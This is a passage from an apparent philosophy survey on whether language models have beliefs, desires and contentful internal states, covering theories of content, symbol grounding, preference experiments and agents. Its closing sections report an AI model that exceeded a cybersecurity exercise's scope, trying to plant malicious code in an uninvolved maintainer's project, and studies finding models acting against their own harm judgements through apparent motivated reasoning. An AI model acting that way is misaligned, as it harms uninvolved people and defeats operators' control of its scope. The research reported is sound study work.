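| Lewis's functionalism | Internal states with most of the causal roles that everyday psychology gives to belief and desire | A single internal state that responds to information, affects many kinds of output and combines with goals to guide action |
| Psychofunctionalism | The processes that scientific psychology finds in people | A detailed match with human processing, including its characteristic errors and limits |
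| Shea's functionalism | For a mind, a suitable set of related states; for belief, the relations that hold in people | A stable system of internal states that affect one another, and then a comparison of their roles with human ones |
| Language of thought | Structured inner symbols and processes that respond to their structure, in any material | Parts of representations that the network uses again in new combinations, and that affect its inferences |
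| Biological naturalism | Causal powers equivalent to those of the brain | Physical evidence that the hardware has those powers, once someone identifies them; no fact about the program is enough |
| Phenomenal intentionality | Conscious experience, but no particular material or algorithm as such | Evidence that the network is conscious, together with evidence about what its experiences present to it |

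## What makes an internal state about the world

Even if an internal state plays the causal role of a belief, it may still be unclear what the belief is about. Suppose one internal state causes a language model to answer "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. That state might represent the city, or it might represent only the word "Warsaw" and the words that tend to occur near it. Theories of content are meant to explain what makes a state about one thing rather than another, most of them without assuming that anyone already understands or means anything.

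### Flies, bees and the possibility of error

Beliefs can be false, so a theory of content has to explain how a state can be wrong about something. The simplest theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, can't explain this. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with the standard example of a frog. Passing flies cause a neural state that makes the frog snap at them, but bees occasionally cause the same state. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent error.

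Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on Fred Dretske's theory, a state carries the information that P only if P is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. Information in this sense cannot be false, so to allow for error, Dretske tied a state's content to a period of learning. The state represents what it carried information about at the end of that period, and it can misrepresent afterwards.

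Other theorists require only that the state make P more probable. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose half the sentences a model reads have plural subjects, and a certain activation pattern indicates singular or plural correctly nine times out of ten. Knowing the pattern reduces our uncertainty about whether the subject is plural from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the pattern carries about 0.53 bits of information about this.

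Many things meet a condition like this. Fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, and a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. Yetman therefore adds that the system must be able to use the information, that using it must enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and that the state must help cause that behaviour. Mopping up milk with the map, unlike finding one's way with it, doesn't use its information about streets. Yetman argues that language models have representations in this sense, but leaves open whether these represent the world or only features of text.

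Jerry Fodor tried to explain error by comparing the causes of a thought. Zebras cause thoughts of zebras, and so do mules painted with stripes. But the mules have this effect only because zebras do, and the reverse isn't true. Fodor concluded that the thought is about zebras and is mistaken when a mule causes it. The frog is a harder case for him because flies and bees both set off its neural state by being small, dark and in motion, so neither connection clearly depends on the other.

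On Fodor's theory, a text-only model's internal states seem to be about words rather than the things they name. Zebras affect those states only through the word "zebra" and the sentences around it. The model could still respond to the word if zebras had no influence on what people write, but zebras would have no effect on the model if it didn't respond to words. Its connection to zebras therefore depends on its connection to the word. A defender could answer that zebras affect people only through patterns of light and sound, and nobody concludes that people can think only about light and sound.

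### Maps that a system uses

A map represents a city partly because the distances between points on the paper mirror the distances between places. According to structural theories, some mental representations work the same way. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the best-known example, place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another. In several models of how rats plan routes, the rat uses these connections to find a short path before setting off.

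Structural similarity is easy to find, however. In one of Williams's examples, the distances between points in the activation space of a frog's neurons happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Nobody would say that the frog represents asteroids. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, and Williams divides this into two conditions:

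- The system's processing has to respond to the internal relations in question. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and their colours might mirror something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
- The system's success at its tasks has to depend on how well those relations match the ones outside. The asteroids fail this condition, because they make no difference to how well the frog does.

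Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition. Williams reports a study in which Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) examined how models name capital cities. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations that changed its leading answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector when the model was about to name a different country. With China, for example, the model produced "Beijing". Often the vector only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

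The second condition is harder to test because patterns in text themselves mirror the world. Some models' internal states for colour words are arranged a little like the colours, but this may be because writers use the words for similar colours in similar ways. Williams suggests looking for cases where patterns in text differ from the facts. For example, writers probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs more closely, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more. But first they would have to decide whether good performance means giving true answers or predicting what people write.

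### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan and others take content to depend on function. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. Similarly, the frog's neural state helped earlier frogs survive because it led them to flies. Its function is to detect flies, so when a bee sets it off, it has misfired.

This explains how error is possible, but philosophers disagree about what the function is. Karen Neander argued that the corresponding state in toads represents small, dark, moving things. If so, a toad that snaps at a small, dark bee has represented it correctly and is only unlucky. Shea prefers to say that the frog's state is about flies, or nutritious objects, because frogs would not have kept the habit of snapping if small dark things had been inedible. A language model raises a similar question, because training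 may favour an internal state both for tracking the word "Warsaw" and for tracking the city.

Natural selection is only one possible source of functions. Shea also includes learning from feedback, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network is similar enough to natural selection to count. Mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce error, but they don't think this difference matters, since both processes make it meaningful to say that a state performs its function badly.

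### Meaning from a place in reasoning

According to conceptual role theories, which Ned Block defended in 1986, a concept gets its meaning from its part in a person's reasoning. For example, anyone who means "and" by a word is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer A from "A and B". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that language models can learn such roles from text, because how people use words in writing shows how their concepts are related. They add that words such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they don't clearly refer to anything.

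Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that a pattern of inference has no meaning by itself. An electronic AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which matches the pattern for "and", but 1 could stand for "true", "on" or "high voltage". They conclude that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if what it joins can be true or false, and they deny that the model's sentences can be true or false.

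A defender of conceptual roles would say that the whole web of inferences gives the joined sentences their content, just as it does for "and". But if every meaning depends on the whole web, a change anywhere might alter all of them, an old difficulty that Millière and Buckner mention. They also point out that the roles in Block's theory include links to perception and action. A text-only model has no straightforward equivalent of these links, so his theory offers less clear support for attributing content to such models than Piantadosi and Hill's version does.

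### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tried to learn a first language from a dictionary would look up one unknown word and find only other unknown words. A model that learns from text alone seems to be in the same position, since it learns how words relate to one another but never encounters what they stand for.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) made a similar point with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without understanding English, becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself, with replies like those the other islander would have sent. But it has never come across a coconut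 and, according to Bender and Koller, has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. If the islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus won't know what it is or how it works.

Cats can affect a model indirectly, because they cause people to write about cats and that writing affects the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein add that any causal theory has to allow for indirect connections. A barometer reading indicates a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, even though neither causes the other. But Williams sees a significant obstacle in the loose link between words and things, since people often write about coconuts that are absent, imaginary or already eaten.

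Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use a different kind of causal chain, which runs through a community of speakers. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy first hears of the mathematician Peano from a website that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When she repeats the claim, she says something false, but it is still about Peano. She can refer to him without having met him or knowing anything true about him, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. If language models belong to the community in the same way, their words can refer too.

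It isn't clear that they do belong. Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, required the person who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as before. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think a very undemanding intention would be enough, but admit they have no clear argument that models have even that. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention, since engineers build it to carry on using words as people have used them. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement altogether, partly because young children refer to things without seeming to intend anything so sophisticated. These arguments would show at most that the word "coconut" in a model's output refers to coconuts, not that anything inside the model represents them.

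**A clever enough reader can infer what produced a text.** Scientists learned about things too small to see by asking what could produce the patterns they observed. Goldstein and Levinstein think that an octopus or a language model could likewise form hypotheses about what produces the signals it receives. They cite experiments by Adam Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on symbols from a hidden random process. The process works like someone who secretly switches between several loaded dice and announces only the rolls. An ideal observer would track the probability that each die is in use. The researchers found the corresponding probabilities in the networks' activations, arranged in the geometric pattern that the theory predicted.

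These networks had received only symbols, yet they had learned the structure of the process that produced those symbols. The result doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, because a network could represent that there are three hidden states without representing that they are dice. Text about coconuts is far richer and links coconuts to trees, hunger and hammers, but for each of these we can again ask whether the network represents what it is or only how it relates to the others.

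Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that in practice the structure is rich enough to connect words with things. Models trained on different languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers can align the arrangements and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. Researchers have also matched models' internal patterns with those of systems that process images. Søgaard calls this a weak kind of reference, because it connects words with another representation of the world and not with the world itself. A critic could object that the researchers, not the model, do the matching, so it may show what someone could learn from the model rather than what the model represents.

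**Many models no longer learn only from text.** Some process images and words together, so that a picture of a cat and the word "cat" produce related internal states. Others control robots, such as Google's PaLM-E, which can pick out a bag of crisps from other objects and fetch it when someone types a request. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore think the sceptic would gain little by showing that text-only models lack internal states about the world. But adding a camera doesn't automatically give a model's states content, because the frog's eyes gave it plenty of contact with flies and bees without settling which of them its state was about.

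### Whether a model's sentences mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more radical objection, which they think holds even if language models don't need direct contact with things. They argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, because a sentence has a meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produced it with suitable intentions, and language models have no such intentions.

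Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise starts from ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to matter more than how her listeners understood her. They extend this to pronouns and to words like "tall", whose meaning depends on a comparison. They then extend it to all language, because any set of marks could belong to many possible languages.

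On this account, speakers don't have to think consciously about conventions, and an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker says. For example, Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and the one that leads her to speak determines what she means.

They give several reasons why language models lack even implicit intentions. Tokenizers often split words at points unrelated to meaning. The word "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to an animal or sports equipment. Training teaches the model only which tokens tend to follow which. The same model can also give inconsistent answers to the same question, because a program picks each token partly at random.

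The point about vectors is true only of the first step, before attention mixes in information from earlier words. In later layers, "bat" can have one vector after "the cave was full of" and another after "he swung the". If this difference also determines whether the model goes on to write about wings or cricket, then the model has an internal state connected with its output in roughly the way an implicit intention should be. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the state represents animals, but they would need a theory of content that excludes it, and the facts about tokenizers don't provide one.

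Interpretationists could reject the second premise for the reasons Lederman and Mahowald gave when they discussed invented names. Someone could also reject the first premise, as Pepp does for borrowed names.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's outputs are meaningless, and that people can learn so much from them because readers supply a pretend meaning, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out a sentence. They accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the copier preserves what the author meant, but argue that a language model preserves only patterns. If another community's language had the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as one trained on English.

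Such a community is hard to imagine, though, because the statistics of English texts depend largely on what the words mean and what the world is like. If "coconut" meant lightning, people wouldn't write about cracking coconuts open to drink the milk. And if two communities did produce identical texts about different things, someone who thinks reference depends on history would say that the two models' words refer to different things despite their identical weights.

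Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about outputs, a model could still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a person who recites French sentences without knowing any French. The sentences may not mean anything when this person says them, but the person still has a mind.

### Trained only to predict words

Another argument is that a system trained only to predict words does nothing more than predict words. In the 2021 paper that made the phrase "stochastic parrots" famous, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote that language models produce text without intending to communicate, and without any picture of the world or of what a reader is thinking. Their reason was that nothing in a model's training involves telling someone else what it thinks.

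Millière and Buckner would call this the redescription fallacy. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Alex Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two arguments in this reasoning. One is that training already explains the model's behaviour, so we don't need to mention beliefs. The other is that a system trained this way cannot have the mental state in question.

The first argument works only if the two explanations compete and the explanation from training is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that they usually compete. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting what comes after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem, so a model might learn to reason in order to predict. They also doubt that the explanation from training is better, since it fits any output equally well after the fact. The hypothesis that a model can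 work out what people believe is riskier and more informative, because it implies that the model will also do well on other tasks that require this ability.

They do think the explanations compete in one case. A model trained on many descriptions of conscious experience would produce similar descriptions whether or not it was conscious. The same is presumably true of beliefs, so the words "I believe that" in a model's output are poor evidence on their own that it believes anything.

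The second argument requires a claim about which histories make a mental state possible, and Grzankowski and colleagues think cognitive science is too undeveloped to support such a claim with confidence. They also question how the argument describes a model's training. A model may learn to represent what writers are thinking because this helps it predict what they write. When developers then train it on people's ratings, it may learn to represent what people want. These possibilities weaken the argument, but they don't show that any model has such representations.

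### What different kinds of training select for

If content depends on function, it matters what a model was trained to do. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard yet. A model that still says "Warsaw" has given a false answer, but it has correctly predicted what most people would write. Whether it has made a mistake depends on whether it is supposed to give true answers or predict what people write.

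Pretraining reinforces a common continuation even when it is false. Developers later train many models on human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the model. Raters often look for accuracy, so an answer can get a low score because it is false. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that this kind of training can give internal states the function of tracking the world, and Williams reaches a similar conclusion. Mollo and Millière hold that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for internal states to have that function.

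Their argument has a weakness, because raters reward what they *believe* is true. A rater who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will prefer the wrong answer, so training arguably selects for whatever raters accept. This resembles the dispute over whether the frog's state is about flies or about small dark things. Mollo and Millière could reply, as Shea does for the frog, that raters tend to approve true answers and that developers rely on their approval for this reason. The problem is smaller when the reward depends on something like whether a program runs correctly, rather than on a rater's opinion.

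Pretraining might also be enough to give a model internal states about the world. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook, so training for prediction may select for states that track the world. Similarly, natural selection favours frogs that leave more descendants, but nobody thinks the frog's state represents descendants. Williams agrees this is possible. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, a pretrained model might start from the real capitals and then introduce errors. But it might equally rely on word patterns throughout, and only experiments on that model can show which it does.

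Søgaard objects to giving later training such importance. A pretrained model might already be so good at dialogue that further training changes none of its weights. The original and the "trained" version would then be identical, but on Mollo and Millière's view only the second could refer to the world. If people shared copies of both online, some copies would refer and others wouldn't, even though the files would be identical, which Søgaard finds absurd. Supporters of functions can answer that history often matters in this way, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, but it is less obvious that internal states are like banknotes in this respect.

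*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a model's present use determines its functions. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. A part of the chatbot gets its function from how it contributes to this purpose, even if nobody knows the part exists. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming the plates was one of the minerals' functions.

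Under this proposal, an internal state misrepresents the capital of Poland if its function is to carry information about the capital and it fails to. The paper argues that this suits researchers who study how models work internally, because they usually want to know why a model fails at its present task, regardless of what its training rewarded.

Content therefore changes with use. If a novelist uses the chatbot to write about an imaginary Poland, the same state may no longer function to track the real capital. The states of Dennett's coin detector changed content in the same way when the machine was moved to Panama. Anyone who thinks that people have original intentionality will say that deployment gives a model only the derived kind, since the content of its states depends on what its users want. Dennett would not see this as an objection, because he thinks all intentionality is derived.

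### How human the processing has to be

None of these theories requires a network to process information as people do. A state can carry information, or have the function of carrying it, in any material and under any algorithm. A structural theory only requires the relations between internal states to preserve the pattern of the relations they represent, so adding a vector to get from a country to its capital would satisfy it as well as any process in a brain. Conceptual role theories come closest to requiring human likeness, because a network's concepts can match ours only if it draws roughly the inferences we draw, but they don't restrict the mechanism that produces those inferences.

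The theories disagree about whether a model that has seen only text can represent the world. On Piantadosi and Hill's theory, such a model can have meaningful concepts without any contact with what they are about. If carrying information is enough, the model can represent the city of Warsaw as well as the word "Warsaw", because text carries information about both. Fodor's theory seems to imply that it represents the word rather than the city, unless the indirect route through text is no worse than the route through our eyes. On a structural theory, the answer depends on the results of experiments like the one Williams proposes. On Mollo and Millière's view, models later trained on human ratings are better candidates than models with pretraining alone. On the deployment proposal, a model with pretraining alone could represent Warsaw if people used it to answer questions about geography. On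 these last two views, examining a network's weights and activations could never be enough to establish what its states are about, because that also depends on how the network was trained or what people use it for.

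## Evidence from behaviour, in controlled tests and in agents at work

A network could have internal states with clear content and still have no beliefs or desires. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a language model might satisfy the main theories of content yet behave in too disorganised a way to count as pursuing anything. Interpretationists would then say it has no beliefs. Representationalists also need evidence about behaviour, because they hold that an internal state is a belief only if it helps guide what the system does.

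### What behaviour would have to show

Suppose a travel assistant that runs on a language model tells a user that the last train home leaves at 11 pm. If it believes this, it should give the same time when the user rephrases the question, and it shouldn't advise the user to catch a train at midnight. If the user pastes in a notice that a strike has cancelled all evening trains, it should stop recommending the 11 pm train. If it wants to get the user home, it should then suggest a taxi. Evidence of beliefs and desires therefore has to come from more than one answer, because the behaviour has to be stable and coherent, respond to evidence, and include sensible steps towards a goal.

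An assistant that changes its answer after reading about the strike is updating, whereas one that changes it because the user wrote "final train" instead of "last train" is unstable. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, can accept the split or leave both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think such behaviour suggests that models can use game theory. A sceptic could say that earlier text in a conversation affects later text, whatever it is about. To test this, researchers could replace the earlier round with an irrelevant passage of the same length and see whether the offers still went up.

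The philosopher Grace Helton has argued that a state isn't a belief unless it can change in response to strong counter-evidence. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. For example, Xie and colleagues (2021) compared GPT-2 with an ideal reasoner that had to work out from a few examples what kind of answer was wanted. Like the ideal reasoner, GPT-2 improved quickly as the examples accumulated. This reply covers only beliefs at work in the current conversation. What the weights store about the train timetable doesn't change, so the model will tell the next user about the 11 pm train again. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that, on Helton's view, models might have beliefs within a conversation but none stored in their weights.

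### Preferences between tasks

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, using outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The stated preferences of more capable models were stronger and fitted together better. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that models in such studies never face the consequences of what they say. They therefore had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then do the ones they had chosen. They ran three experiments:

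- Each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 5 or 10 items. Some tasks were tedious, like converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors.
- Each model saw 900 pairs of questions and answered one from each pair. Most came from the website Quora, but the researchers wrote 20 "leisure" questions to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write about anything.
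- Each model saw 720 pairs of work tasks from different industries and started on one from each pair. The researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens, but the models had no way of knowing this when they chose.

Wang and colleagues converted the choices into scores like those of chess players. If one option scores d points more than another, the model should choose it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

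The typical gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was 600 points, which means a 97% probability of choosing the favourite over the other. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. This lowered a question's score by 310 points, so an otherwise similar question without an unwelcome answer should be chosen about 86% of the time. The models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative.

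To measure coherence, the researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' earlier finding on stated preferences.

A lack of cycles is weak evidence of desire, though. A program that always picks the alphabetically first question never produces a cycle, and nobody would say it wants anything. Several models' choices also depended heavily on which option came first. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated this position bias separately, so their scores describe the preferences that remain after removing it. It is still odd for a preference to depend on the order of the options, although people show some order effects too.

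The researchers built the leisure questions from text that models already tend to produce, so a model may choose them simply because the answers are easy for it to generate. A hungry animal that prefers grapes to cucumber will usually work harder for grapes. If models wanted to do the leisure tasks, we would likewise expect them to do other things for the chance to do them. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' performance by appealing to their preferences, with no reliable effect. If a model won't work for what it prefers, "preference" may mean only a stable tendency to choose, which is how Wang and colleagues use the word.

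Another problem is that a model's stated values are a poor guide to its choices. According to Wang and colleagues, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found that models' actions often departed substantially from the values they stated. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models state almost identical values, more alike than people's, but often don't behave accordingly. Yamin and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated preferences with the preferences their choices revealed and found only moderate coherence.

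### One question in two formats

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested a different kind of coherence. They gave six models a description of what a user likes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In one format, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, they named two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to have no preference between them.

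Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $300 for one flight and $380 for another. It should then also estimate that the two flights would be equally good for the user if the second cost $80 more than the first. If it gives a difference of $30 instead, no single set of values fits all three answers.

Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to each question, so chance variation doesn't explain the large disagreements they found, which were mainly between the two formats. The models were judging what a user wanted, so the results bear on their beliefs about the user rather than any desires of their own. An interpretationist should hesitate to say that such a model believes the second flight is worth $380 to the user, because that belief predicts its answers in only one format.

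People also fail tests like this. Ford and colleagues note that people sometimes report cyclical preferences, mostly among options they value almost equally, but that gross violations are rare once researchers allow for random variation. If an ascription of belief only has to be approximately right, the size of a model's inconsistencies matters more than whether it has any.

### What a failure on a small variant proves

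*Deflating Deflationism* compares the sceptic's reasoning to that of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but only as well as chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor starts to wonder whether the student cheated or memorised the answers. *Deflating Deflationism* sets out the corresponding argument about language models in three steps:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
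2. The model fails on some task of this type.
3. The capacity is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

Small changes to a test story can make a model fail, and critics have used this as evidence against the claim that models can work out what other people believe. Such a failure doesn't prove that the model never had the capacity, as critics sometimes say it does, because something else may have prevented the model from using it. For example, many models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". A tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network never receives the separate letters. *Deflating Deflationism* compares this to a problem with eyesight rather than with thinking.

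Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study people recognise both that someone can fail despite having a competence and that someone can succeed without it, while those who study language models mostly use the distinction to discount successes. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can make a competent model fail.

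**Extra demands of the test.** Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering the question requires making explicit judgements about grammar, which is a different ability from keeping track of grammar. Unequal conditions can also make models look less capable than they are. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen (2023) gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

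**Too little computation.** Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a language model that can repeat some of its internal processing before it answers. In one test, it had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. With the same weights, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

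A second process can interfere with a competent one. For example, the network that learned to add by rotation already contained much of that method while memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

What counts as an extra demand can be unclear. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that models could match people on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did much worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which the models of the time did badly without a tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

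Another reply to the robustness argument is that people make similar errors. People who study the words "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark, and early or smaller language models often did the same. We don't conclude from these errors that people have no memory or know nothing about the Bible. *Deflating Deflationism* suggests that some of models' false statements may also come from associations between related ideas, which would not show that models can only associate ideas.

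Someone could use these replies to excuse any failure. The cases from Hu and Frank, Lampinen, and Geiping and colleagues are convincing because the researchers removed the obstacle and the model then succeeded. If nobody has done this, the failure still counts against the model. The distinction between competence and performance also helps less with desires than with abilities. Unlike a sum, the choice between writing metaphors and sorting words has no right answer, so if a model chooses differently when the options swap places, neither choice is a failed attempt at the right one.

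### Agents that act over many steps

A system that only answers questions has fewer opportunities than an agent to show that it is pursuing a goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an agent consists of a language model and a harness. The harness is a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out its requests to use tools, and gives it the results.

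A coding agent asked to repair a login page may write a plan, search the files, change some code and run tests. If a test fails, it may give up its first idea and try another. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to explain this by saying that the agent has beliefs about the code, wants to meet the user's request and intends to follow its current plan. This explanation is useful because it covers so many different actions. To find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to the plan, researchers would also need to look at its activations.

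Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless have three doubts about ascribing goals to agents. One is that the user sets the goal, so the agent's apparent desire depends on explicit instructions. But people also acquire desires from instructions, as when an employee takes on a project, and the user rarely specifies the intermediate goals. The coding agent had to work out for itself that getting a certain test to pass would help. The objection does suggest that an agent may have no desires when nobody has given it a task.

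Some evidence suggests that agents don't only pursue the goals that users give them. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran simulations with models from six developers. It distinguished harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request, from cases where a model pursues its own motivations. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the simulations don't measure how common they are in ordinary use. The simulations also don't show whether a model's own motivations came from training, from the details of the scenario, or from stories about machines in the training data.

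Another doubt is that many agents remember nothing from earlier sessions, so they never build up a lasting set of beliefs. This matters for whether an agent has a long-term outlook, but it matters less for explaining what the agent does within a session, because even a desire that lasts only an hour can explain what the agent does during that hour. The software that runs the model can also save notes and give them to the model later, so the limitation belongs to particular systems and not to language models in general.

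The most difficult doubt is that pretraining, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests all influence an agent, with no clear hierarchy to settle conflicts between them. Raphaël Millière (2025) argues that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than real deliberation about what to do. People have conflicting motives too, but we can often predict which they will act on. A parent who wants to finish a report will usually stop if a child is hurt. If an agent resolved such conflicts differently with each trivial change of wording, ascribing desires to it would not help us predict its behaviour. Researchers can test this by making an agent's goals conflict and then varying what it knows.

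### An agent that judged an act harmful and did it anyway

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated network with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model exceeded the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

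In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the act and added statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model carry on with the task or asked it direct questions about the situation.

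With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the act would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 statements, it still went ahead in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often took actions that, by their own answers, would cause harm. But the wording of the question affected this result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

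One interpretation is that Mythos 5 believed the act was harmful but wanted to complete the task more than it wanted to avoid harm. People often act against their own judgement, as when they drive too fast while admitting it is dangerous. We still say they believe it is dangerous because the belief affects other things they do, such as slowing down when their children are in the car. The replays contain faint signs of a similar effect. In some runs, a model dropped a plan against one target after reasoning about harm, but later went ahead with one against the maintainer.

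Alternatively, the model may have believed while it was working that the maintainer was simulated. It often said so, but for bad reasons. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding tool, though a human programmer might use one too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite one. Mythos 5 also gave such reasons more often than less capable Claude models did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore suspect a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of completing the task, though they call their evidence about its origin indirect.

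Another possibility is that no belief about harm influenced the model's action. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The information in the summary could affect the model's answer if someone asked, but it may have had no effect on what the model did next. On Lewis's theory, that would be a reason to deny that the model believed it, since a belief is supposed to influence both what we say and what we do. A sceptic about beliefs in general could add that the summary described a plan already under way, so the most likely continuation was the plan's next step, whereas a question about ethics makes a different kind of text likely.

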